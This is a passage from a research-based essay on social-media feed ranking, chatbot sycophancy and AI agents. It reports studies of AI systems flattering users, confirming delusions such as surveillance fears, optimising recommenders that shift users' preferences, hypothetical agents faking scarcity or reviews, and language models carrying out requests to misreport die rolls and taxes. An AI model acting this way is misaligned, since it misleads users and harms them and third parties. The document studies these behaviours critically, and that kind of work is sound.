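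Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The margins of error were wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. While people were reading, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw fewer flagged posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more, but the final survey showed no lasting change in emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

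The experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents without their noticing. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, it does not show that X's own ranking had this effect. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts drew no more than milder political ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore promote politics without specifically promoting hostility.

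Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test, trying five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, another also moved insults and outrage down, and a third added news from reliable sources. On average across the five, an index of dislike between the parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not change detectably.

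If dislike compounded through a feedback loop, several months of a different feed should have produced a much larger change than one week. The two experiments show no sign of this, but the comparison is rough because they used different rankings and measures, and Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers.

### The null results and what they could have missed

The largest experiments before these found almost no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics to test changes to Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a large sample of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil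 content. Yet their political knowledge, positions on issues and dislike of the other party did not change significantly. Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and also found no effect on polarisation.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to produce the suspected harm in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a video site with YouTube videos and manipulated its recommendations to create "filter bubbles", which repeat one point of view, and "rabbit holes", which lead to more and more extreme videos. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their political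 views.

These results are strong evidence against the popular idea that an evening of recommendations can turn an ordinary viewer into an extremist. Random assignment also rules out that angry people sought out angry feeds.

Slow changes are harder to rule out. Suppose a feed shifts a reader's opinion by 0.02 standard deviations a week. If these changes don't fade, her opinion has moved by 0.14 after seven weeks and by 1.04 after a year. If a tenth of the accumulated change fades each week, it has moved by 0.10 after seven weeks and by 0.20 after a year, where it levels off. A 23-minute experiment would show almost nothing in either case, and a seven-week experiment could hardly distinguish the two, although in the first case the reader ends up with a very different opinion.

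The Facebook and Instagram experiments removed a ranking that most participants had been using for a long time, as Gauthier and colleagues did when they switched off X's algorithm. If the ranking had already changed whom people followed and what they believed, removing it for three months might have little effect. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding something new, but they added it only briefly.

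Experiments on individuals also miss any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose that 10 per cent of posts on a platform were hostile before it began ranking them by engagement. People who post there then learn what spreads and make 14 per cent of their posts hostile, and the ranking raises the share in a user's feed to 17 per cent. An experiment that moves her to a chronological feed measures a difference of 3 points, because 14 per cent of the posts in her new feed are still hostile, but the ranking has added 7 points in total. The Los Angeles policing trial had the same weakness. Milli and colleagues raise the possibility that ranking changes what people post, but they did not measure it.

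Other effects may appear only in the group as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would spread users' attention more evenly over the leading accounts they already follow, making the overall political debate less segregated. Surveys of how much each user dislikes the other party would miss this. But this is an estimate of what would happen under a different feed, and less segregation does not necessarily change anyone's mind.

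A defender of the platforms can fairly say that undetected effects are not evidence of harm. Long-run effects could also be smaller than short-run ones if people get bored. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that at least one widely used feed modestly changed some political opinions in a particular direction. Nobody has measured the effects of years of such ranking.

### Which Bob should the feed serve?

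Even a modest effect creates a problem for the platforms' defence, because if the feed helped produce a want, satisfying it does not show that the user would have chosen the same thing without the feed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using models in which a person's score for an action depends on his state of mind.

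In their main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. In each round the system can show him one or leave him alone, and a single showing turns him into a believer. The original Bob scores a showing at −100 and the believer scores it at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0 throughout, a simplified version with three rounds looks like this:

| Who judges | Showing conspiracies every round | Leaving Bob alone |
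|---|---|---|
| The original Bob, all three rounds | −300 | 0 |
| The believer, all three rounds | +300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |

The original Bob would rather the system left him alone, and the believer is glad that it didn't. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender trained to maximise total engagement over time comes closest to the last row, because each click comes from the user as he is when he clicks. In symbols it maximises

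*R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂) + …

where *a* is the system's action in a round, θ is the user's state of mind at the time, and *R* is the score he gives the action in that state. The action in one round can change θ in the next, so the system can raise its total by making the user easier to please. With three or more rounds, it scores best by converting Bob, and nobody at the company needs to have intended this.

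Planning less far ahead would prevent this conversion, since over two rounds the gain only cancels the loss. But it could encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. The example also describes a perfect planner, while many real recommenders barely plan ahead. It is therefore a reason to look for such effects, not evidence that any platform has them.

Letting the original Bob decide works badly when his first state of mind is the worse one. If he already believes conspiracy theories when he joins, a system that serves his first wishes will keep showing them to him, and if he later has doubts, it scores best by winning him back. Carroll and colleagues take another difficulty from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who describes a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so serving his first wish would make him miserable.

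Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either allows questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals permits influence only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. This rule would leave Bob alone, which seems right. But it would also stop a tutor from teaching a child who hates the piano and would come to love it, if the child scored lessons the way Bob scores conspiracies. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

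In a 2023 paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argue that an AI system that does what people intend can still be unsafe, because it can reshape their intentions. They think it should also preserve people's agency, roughly their ability to keep forming and pursuing their own goals. By that standard, converting Bob could be wrong if it left him less able to change his mind again, even if he never regretted it.

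This standard explains why we worry more about Bob than about the piano pupil, who gains a skill and can still quit. But people may reasonably narrow their own futures, for example by entering a monastery. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to do more of the judging about whether people's agency is at risk. If a feed overrode its users' choices in order to protect their agency, it would take some of that agency away.

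### Teachers, advertisers and friends

A natural reply is that something always shapes what people want. Schools teach children to like books they would never have opened, advertisers make people want shoes, and friends persuade each other to take up politics or leave bad marriages. If changing someone's preferences were wrong in itself, these would all be wrong too. The piano example supports this reply, because the same scores can describe manipulation or a good education.

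Whether a change lasts doesn't distinguish them either. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions did not shift back when the algorithm was turned off, but a good reading lesson shouldn't wear off in seven weeks either.

The reason for the influence is a better test. A school can tell parents why it teaches a book, and parents can object. A ranking that maximises engagement moves a reader towards whatever she responds to. Whether she becomes more interested in gardening or more afraid of immigrants, nobody has decided that the change would be good for her. Friends can also have selfish motives, but they usually have to keep dealing with the person they have influenced.

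It also matters whether people can see the influence and resist it. A pupil knows she is in a lesson, but most participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues did not notice that their feeds had changed. A friend who argues for a party has to give his opinion openly, while a feed can have the same effect by ranking one true post above another, which gives the reader no argument to answer.

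Advertising is the closest comparison, since advertisers also try to profit by changing what people want, and they test which versions of an advert work. But adverts are usually labelled, and readers can guess that the seller wants their money. The comparison shows that feeds are not uniquely suspect, but it doesn't show that they are neutral.

Platforms could let people choose a ranking beforehand, with a plain description of what it promotes, and later show them which accounts they had followed because of it. This would be more informative than asking users whether they are happy with the result, because Bob the believer would say yes. Offering the choice might not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform. Under the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

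## Chatbots that agree: how a belief or plan grows in conversation

A social media feed selects from existing posts, but a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who has just told it what she thinks and often what she hopes to hear. If the reply supports her opinion, she reads a better-written version of it and builds on that version in her next message.

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define it as excessive or uncritical validation of a user's claims, judgements or feelings. They find that it differs greatly from human flattery. A human flatterer wants something from the person he flatters, and colleagues who overhear him may mock him, whereas a chatbot has nothing to gain and usually nobody overhears it. A chatbot will also often drop a position it took one message earlier when the user pushes back.

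### Training on approval

A company can unintentionally build a chatbot that flatters its users. Developers first train a language model to continue text. Then, typically, people rate or compare its replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people rate agreement a little too generously, this training teaches the chatbot to agree with users.

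On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company wrote that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Giving approval more weight can put a flattering reply ahead of a better, franker one even if users' tastes stay the same, just as changing the weights in a feed's ranking can change which posts come first.

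According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers thought the new version seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in trials preferred it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can click thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad.

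### How much do chatbots agree?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the writer in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The voters' verdicts are not authoritative and mostly reflect American manners, but a model with independent opinions would presumably not side with the person they blamed half the time.

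In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran similar tests on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They compared its default behaviour with its behaviour when they instructed it to put either accuracy or agreement first.

| Test | Accuracy first | Default | Agreement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer that matches the user's stated view (50% would be neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
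| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Clears both sides when each tells the same quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Ends with the right answer after a user repeatedly argues for a wrong one | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

All three versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test without user pressure. The default model therefore gave up answers it could otherwise get right when it was under pressure, and a written instruction prevented much of this. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so the largest current systems may score better or worse.

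In discussions of policy questions with 200 people, the accurate version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default, and people trusted it less. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how readily it disagreed, so people may have disliked the tone. Either way, a company that trained its model on those ratings would push it back towards agreement.

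### A quarrel in four messages

Suppose Ruth's sister Anna cancels an hour before Ruth's birthday dinner. Ruth is hurt and half inclined to phone Anna, but instead she describes the evening to an agreeable chatbot and asks whether she is overreacting. The chatbot replies that her feelings make sense and that cancelling so late was disrespectful.

In her second message, Ruth writes that Anna doesn't respect her. She has been thinking about it and remembers two more examples, a forgotten phone call and a remark about her job. She leaves out the week Anna spent looking after Ruth's children, since it isn't an example of disrespect. The chatbot calls the three incidents a pattern.

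Ruth then asks how to deal with someone who treats her like this, and the chatbot recommends setting a boundary, perhaps by staying away from the family's Christmas. Finally, she asks for help wording a message. The chatbot drafts a firm, well-written one, and she changes two words and sends it.

None of these replies has to contain a false statement, and each is a fairly natural answer to the message before it. But in her second message Ruth treats a guess from the first reply as a fact. She then looks for memories that match it, and the resulting pattern seems to call for a policy. By the end, nobody is discussing why Anna cancelled, Ruth is more certain of her belief, and a letter about Christmas has replaced the phone call.

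A single early reply asking what reason Anna had given might have prevented this. A friend could have agreed with Ruth just as readily, but a friend who knew the family would have had her own memories to add, and might have had to face Anna afterwards.

### Less willing to make up

Cheng and colleagues tested part of this story in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator. They read either an AI reply that took the narrator's side or one that agreed with the Reddit users, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not.

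| Difference the sycophantic AI made (7-point scales) | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repairing meant things like apologising or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed a conflict of their own, which they already knew a good deal about. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality in both experiments, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which may partly explain the results.

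The experiments measured what people said they would do and didn't check whether anyone apologised. In the first experiment, the comparison group read a reply that told them the narrator was wrong, so the gap between the groups could come from flattery that made one group surer, criticism that made the other less sure, or both. The results show that the design of the AI changes what its users want to do about a quarrel, but they don't show that an agreeable chatbot leaves people more stubborn than no chatbot would.

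Some evidence suggests that flattery alone does less. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of the paper's studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Withholding approval may not do much for Ruth if nothing in the replies makes her think about Anna.

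### Three weeks of feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues first established that people look to friends and family for emotional support and reassurance much more than they look to AI. Sycophantic AI provided both anyway. The study's main finding was that after one conversation with it, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and felt less need to keep talking about the problem.

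The longest study lasted three weeks and began with 1,400 Americans. Most had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, while a fourth group had none. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask the people close to them. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

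That is a small difference, and users of the sycophantic AI spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the difference arises because users compare people with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13, and the smaller it was, the less satisfied people tended to be with human company. If they are right, the chatbot made Ruth's conversations with her sister seem less satisfying by comparison, and so changed whom she is likely to turn to next time, without changing what she wants from a conversation.

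In the same study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their opinions than users of the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks, though their feeling of being understood did. These results count against the idea that beliefs simply grow stronger week after week. But the researchers cleared the chatbot's memory after every conversation, and participants chose a topic each time, so the chatbot didn't necessarily encourage the same grievance in all twelve conversations.

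When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Certainty without discovery

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational person can go wrong in the same way, not only someone vain or gullible. They imagine a reasoner who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She forms a hypothesis, *h*\*, and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased source would give her examples from the real world, but a sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution of the data *d* she would see if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the examples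 as fresh evidence.

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the reasoner is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers and has seen 2-4-6. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and a 40 per cent chance that it is "any even numbers", the correct rule. Every example would be a run such as 8-10-12 if the first rule were true, but we assume only one in ten would be under the second.

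She tells the chatbot her favourite rule, and it shows her 8-10-12. Her confidence in that rule should now be

0.6 × 1 ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.6 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 94 per cent.

After a second run it is 99.3 per cent. Her sums are all correct, but the rule is false. Nine times out of ten, an unbiased source would have shown her something like 8-2-14, which would have ended her belief in the first rule at once.

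Suppose that of 1,000 such reasoners, 600 name the first rule to the chatbot and 400 name the second, in line with their odds.

| What they name | What the chatbot shows | Number of people | Belief in the false rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising by two | A run | 600 | 93.75% |
| Any even numbers | A run, by chance | 40 | 93.75% |
| Any even numbers | Something else | 360 | 0% |

The average belief in the false rule is 640 × 93.75 ÷ 1,000 = 60 per cent, the same as before. Everyone has become much more certain, but the group as a whole is no nearer the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any set of hypotheses, as long as people name each one in proportion to how likely they think it is. The chatbot has added no information about the world, since its examples depend only on what users told it. If all 1,000 had named the likelier rule, the average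 would have risen to about 94 per cent, further from the truth.

They then ran the number task with 557 people and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The true rule was "all even numbers". Participants saw three sets of numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. After each set, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Sets the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
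|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the chatbot chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot, which had no instructions about which sets of numbers to show, did about as badly as one that the researchers had told to confirm every guess. They told a fifth version to praise people's thinking but let it choose the numbers, and 11.8 per cent of its participants found the rule. With about a hundred people in each group, the difference between that version and the default could be chance, but there is no sign that praise itself made people less likely to find the rule, and the choice of examples seems to matter more.

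Confidence rose only slightly with the default chatbot. Most of the difference between it and the random numbers comes from people who saw random numbers and realised that their first guess was wrong. The default chatbot mainly kept people from discovering this. The task took about five minutes and had no consequences for participants, and people who saw random numbers were the most likely to leave before giving a final rating. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the model may have confirmed guesses for reasons other than a habit of pleasing people. For instance, it may have treated a request for help as a request to check the guess.

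### A million and a half conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models read and graded the conversations. On a test set, their grades were nearly always within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

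They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- *reality distortion*, where a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs;
- *value judgement distortion*, where the user hands moral verdicts over to the AI, for example on whether a partner is abusive;
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over decisions or messages that ought to express her own values.

Ruth's conversation has a little of each. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

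Reality distortion mostly came from the chatbot validating what the user already believed, and seldom from outright invention. It was the only one of the three that usually intensified as the conversation went on, with the user's beliefs growing in number or the picture of events becoming stranger. People who asked for verdicts or scripts tended to keep asking for the same kind of thing. So the escalation in Ruth's story may be more typical of beliefs than of the messages people ask a chatbot to write, although a substantial number of those conversations escalated too.

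In some of the worst conversations, users became convinced that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. They began with a suspicion and brought up everyday events such as technical glitches and coincidences. Over thirty to fifty or more exchanges, Claude treated these as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Other users came to see themselves as prophets or divine beings, and Claude supported those beliefs too. It rarely questioned the surveillance stories or suggested that users see a professional. Many users had asked outright whether they were crazy, which gave Claude an opportunity to slow down.

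These records do not show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming delusional may seek out a chatbot because friends have stopped agreeing, and might have reached the same conclusions alone or in an online forum. Batista and Griffiths's argument gives a reason to think the chatbot's replies contribute, because it applies even to a reasoner with no disorder and no wish to be right. But it does not show how many of these people would have begun to doubt their beliefs again if the chatbot had been more sceptical.

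Sharma and colleagues measured mainly the potential for distortion, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values or does next. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, or acted on them, in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. One wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers don't claim that Claude caused the harm. They saw only single conversations with one company's chatbot, so they missed anyone who regretted a message later and never mentioned it.

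They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where users had acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often expressed some regret. Users therefore give lower ratings when they notice harm, and most users in the conversations rated above average hadn't noticed it.

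Sharma and colleagues used a model that predicts human preferences, of the kind companies use in training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited distortion. This didn't change the share of distorting replies much. Current training on human preferences may not push models hard towards distortion, but it didn't correct it on these prompts either.

### Chatbots that argue back

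A defender of neutrality can point out that conversation with an AI also talks people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to show that dialogue can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, as Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI's Poker Face*. Talking to a language model therefore does not always strengthen what a person already thinks. Someone surrounded by people who share the theory may also struggle to find a patient opponent elsewhere.

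In that study, though, the researchers had instructed the model to persuade, and the participants had not chosen a chatbot that would argue against them. The result shows that a chatbot can weaken a false belief when whoever configures it wants it to. In everyday use, the maker usually writes those instructions. The finding is encouraging about what designers can do, but it doesn't support the claim that everything depends on the user.

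Frantzi and colleagues ran their own experiment with 616 people in Britain. Most of them spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the researchers told the model to take the "not far enough" side, participants moved 0.96 points towards that view on an 11-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation. When they told it to take the opposite side, participants moved 0.38 points the other way. With no instructions on which side to take, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", and those who had started out disagreeing moved the most.

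So the chatbot nudged people towards the view its answers favoured, rather than just repeating their opinions, while flattering them in nearly every conversation. Sycophancy made people feel that the chatbot was on their side and persuasive, but had no detectable link with how much their opinions changed. This is fairly weak evidence that there is no link, because only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy and could be used for comparison. The study also counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model disagreed so gently that the user's view went unchallenged.

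Naveed and Fain found a similar result in discussions of policy. People changed their opinion in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever version of the chatbot they used. The accurate version did lower people's confidence more often, in 13.9 per cent of discussions compared with 3.6 per cent for the default, although this difference became less certain after a correction for the number of tests.

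Together with the results on certainty from Ibrahim and colleagues, this suggests that sycophancy has little effect on settled political or personal opinions in a short conversation. It has more effect when people start with a guess and look for evidence, as in the number task, or when they want a verdict on their own conduct, and Ruth was doing both.

### Where the ignorance came from

None of these cases refutes the user thesis as Morrow worded it, because any harm that follows comes from ignorance, which the thesis allows. Ruth doesn't know why her sister cancelled. People in the number task don't know how the chatbot picks its examples, and people who believe that their colleagues are spying on them are badly mistaken.

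But here the system's replies help to explain the user's ignorance, which in turn helps to explain the harm. Patients who took thalidomide were already ignorant of its dangers, and taking it did not make them more ignorant. Ruth, by contrast, began with a doubt, which is why she asked whether she was overreacting. The doubt was justified, since she didn't know what Anna's behaviour meant. Four messages later it had gone, though she had learned nothing new about Anna. Similarly, the reasoner had a better understanding of her own position when she gave the false rule 60 per cent than when she gave it 99 per cent.

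Some users can be blamed for not realizing that a chatbot is flattering them, such as one who has read the warnings and keeps rephrasing her question until she gets the answer she wants. Her case still fits Danaher's stricter version of the thesis, which counts only ignorance that a person can be blamed for. Other users are much harder to blame. According to Batista and Griffiths, participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic AI as less biased than the alternative. An ordinary user who mistakes agreement for impartiality has little reason to become suspicious. If her aims are decent and she couldn't reasonably have known that the chatbot was flattering her, the stricter thesis fails.

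Users share responsibility in another way, because many of them want agreement. Most people in the blind comparison chose the sycophantic chatbot, and users in the Claude conversations often asked directly for validation. But wanting to feel understood is a common weakness rather than a vice. Like the impatience of Morrow's television viewer, it does limited harm until a product caters to it easily and at any hour.

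The maker can also find out things that the user can't. Ruth sees one conversation and can't tell what a differently trained chatbot would have replied. A company can test two versions on thousands of users and compare what happens to them, or change the instructions and measure the difference, as Naveed and Fain did. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off before the public had used the new version. Courts are now considering how much responsibility this places on makers, but it at least means that a user's ignorance doesn't show that the user alone is responsible.

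## AI agents: means and actions the user did not choose

Ruth's chatbot drafted the message to her sister, but Ruth read it and sent it herself. An AI agent could have sent it. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running programs, placing orders or writing to people. A carpenter decides where each nail goes, but the user of an agent states a goal and the agent picks the means.

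### "Raise my sales this month"

Suppose Nadia, who sells lamps online, gives an agent this instruction, along with access to her shop, mailing list and advertising account. The agent could cut prices, or it could tell visitors that only two lamps are left when the warehouse holds two hundred. It could email every customer once, or pick out the ones who buy impulsively at night and email them daily. It could answer bad reviews, hide them, or write good ones under invented names. And since Nadia mentioned only this month, it could use tricks that will drive customers away next month.

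Ten decisions with two options each allow 1,024 different campaigns, and Nadia's instruction ranks them all by a single number. If honest advertising would bring in an extra £4,000 and a false countdown £5,000, the countdown ranks higher. A human assistant given the same instruction would also have scruples, a fear of getting caught and some idea of what shopkeepers usually mean. An AI agent has only the substitutes for these that its maker's training and instructions provide.

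Real programs have already filled such gaps badly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a review-writing tool that drew sanctions because it turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims. It also mentions ride-sharing algorithms that, to increase profit, urged drivers to move around to create surge prices artificially.

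### Ten rolls of a die

Köbis and colleagues tested whether people ask for worse conduct when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

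The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report for themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
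| A program given a general goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could report for themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever kind of program they were offered, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. The first study is better evidence because random assignment rules out the possibility that dishonest people chose the vaguer program.

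The figure for the dial probably overstates how many people wanted to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so anyone who left the dial in the middle as a compromise counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when they relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

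The researchers' explanation is that most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if it's a 2, report a 6" can hardly avoid seeing themselves that way, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the cheating to the machine without ever putting it into words. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who, when people could write to the machine freely, told it to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

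This explanation fits the order of the three programs well, but it does not explain why honesty fell by 20 points with explicit rules, where participants could not use vagueness as an excuse. Köbis and colleagues had not expected that drop. They also asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern in the answers. So they inferred from what people did that vagueness gives them moral cover, without observing it directly.

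In Morrow's example of the skipper with a conscience, new fishing gear raised his gain from overfishing until it outweighed his conscience. In the die-roll task, the possible gain is 25 cents under every interface, but the interface changes how much a participant's conscience restrains them. Hardly any participants would cheat for the money by hand, even if they wanted it all along, as a defender of neutrality can say. Whoever designs the dial decides how easy it is to cheat without feeling dishonest.

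People used helpers as moral cover long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people deciding how much money to share tended to pick human agents who would give the least away. But the paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a collective risk dilemma, where group members risk losing their money unless together they contribute enough. One possible reason is that a player who has fixed her contributions in advance can't withdraw them in a moment of distrust. Delegating to a machine therefore doesn't always make people behave worse, and much depends on the task and on how they give their instructions.

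### What human helpers refuse

People mostly instruct current AI systems in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for a human helper and for a language model. Participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly as often as with explicit rules and far less often than with the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the model than from the human helper.

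Human and machine helpers differed much more than the requests they received. The researchers paid 975 people to carry out the instructions, with a bonus of up to 50 cents for matching what the writer wanted. They also tested a tax version of the task, in which participants declared earnings and a 35 per cent tax on them went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of helper the instructions meant for the other.

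This effect is separate from moral cover, which leads people using the dial to ask for something worse than they would do themselves. A language model can increase cheating without making anyone's intentions worse, because it may carry out the same request that a person would often have refused. In the die-roll task, people asked for full cheating in 55 of their instructions to machines. Human helpers, complying at 40 per cent, would have carried out 22 of them, while three of the four models tested complied 98 per cent of the time, which comes to 54.

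A system that combined a vague interface with an obedient model could produce both effects at once, though the study didn't test one. The program behind the dial only adjusted numbers and could not refuse. In the tax task, people wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than they wanted human helpers to declare, 82.9 per cent on average against 85.0 per cent. The difference is small for one person but could cost a tax authority a lot of money.

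Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse to cheat. They wrote a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a specific reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly refused to cheat under all six versions, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating under every version except that one. Cheating was somewhat easier to prevent in the tax task, where milder messages at the end of the user's request also worked on most of the models.

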